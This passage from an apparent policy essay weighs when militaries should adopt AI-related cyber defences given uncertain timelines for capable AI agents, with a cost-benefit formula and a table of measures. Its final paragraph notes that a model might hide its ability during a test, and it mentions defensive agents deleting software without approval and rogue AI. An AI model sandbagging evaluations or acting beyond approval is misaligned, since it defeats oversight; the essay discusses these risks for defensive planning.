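| A modest warhead change that starts now is finished | 2036 | 17 | 34 |

The bottom rows show that nobody can use the trend to describe the adversary that a submarine or warhead will face when it enters service, let alone near the end of its life. They are not forecasts, since a 40-hour horizon that doubled 34 times would correspond to more than 300 million years of work for one person, which is a meaningless figure.

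The top rows are more useful. The Pentagon's method for assessing AI systems is due in June 2027 and the assessments are due seven months later, by which time the horizon could be two to four times as long. At the latest pace, the horizon would almost double between the steering committee's quarterly meetings, so a forecast in its January 2027 report could be out of date by the summer.

Some old equipment stays useful even when AI advances quickly. A submarine's hull still lets it hide under hundreds of metres of water, and progress in software engineering doesn't by itself reveal where it is. Its computers, its communications and the suppliers that maintain them are most at risk. Designers can reduce the mismatch between long-lived equipment and fast-changing AI by building hardware to last for decades and making its software and encryption easy to replace. However, attackers might also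 be able to use any route built for updates.

### The cost of the wrong date

An armed force that expects advanced AI too early may buy defences against an adversary that never appears in that form. For example, decoys that hide instructions for an attacking AI may not fool later models. The force might also rush to let its own defensive agents delete software before anyone knows how often they make mistakes, and those mistakes could cause outages. Preparing too early would also leave officials less time for ordinary problems such as the repair backlog.

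Expecting a threat later than it arrives leaves equipment and data exposed. Later fixes cannot protect encrypted messages that an enemy has already recorded. It also leaves less time to train people. Respondents to the national security survey named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

A simple calculation shows when the date matters to a decision. Suppose a defence costs C, and without it an attack by a capable agent would cause a loss of L. If p is the chance that such an attack comes during the period the defence covers, buying it makes sense when

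p × L > C, or p > C / L.

In an invented example, a defence costs $100 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss from an attack by capable AI agents. Buying it is worthwhile only if p, the probability of that attack, exceeds 10 percent. Someone with Erdil's view of AI and someone with Patel's could both decide to buy it. If the loss were only $200 million, p would have to exceed 50 percent, and they might disagree. p is lower than the chance that capable agents exist, because an enemy also has to choose to attack. If the defence works only half the time, the threshold doubles, which makes expensive and unproven defences harder to justify.

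### Choosing defences without knowing the date

An armed force can justify some measures without any AI forecast because they are already worthwhile against human hackers or faulty software. The case for other measures depends heavily on when capable AI agents arrive.

| Measure | If capable agents arrive in 2027 | If they arrive in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving each user and AI only the access it needs | Limits how far an agent can go | Limits human spies and faulty models in the meantime |
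| Repairing known flaws faster | Removes the easiest ways in | Stops ordinary criminals too |
| Encryption that engineers can replace | Allows a quick response to a new weakness | Useful after any discovery in mathematics |
| Clean backups and practice with the network off | Shortens an outage | Equally useful after jamming, accidents or human attacks |
| Defensive agents that may delete software without approval | Perhaps necessary before anybody fully trusts them | Developers have years to test them |
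| Hunter-killer AI to chase a rogue AI | Probably too late to build safely | An early design would probably suit the wrong adversary |

The first four are worth starting at once, although they compete for money and skilled staff. For the last two, a planner could choose in advance an event that would trigger them, instead of a year. For example, the armed force would move its defensive agents from limited trials to wider use if an AI completed a long attack on a realistic network while human defenders were trying to catch it. This kind of trigger is a more direct measure of what defenders care about than a time horizon on software tasks, and they could use it without deciding whether Patel or Erdil is right.

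Somebody has to run the test and have the authority to act on the result. Respondents to the survey said the government had no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control. A model might also hide its ability during the test, or an enemy might build a better one in secret. Militaries therefore can't wait for a trigger before they start on slow measures, because a navy can't redesign a submarine's communications in the few months between one doubling and the next.
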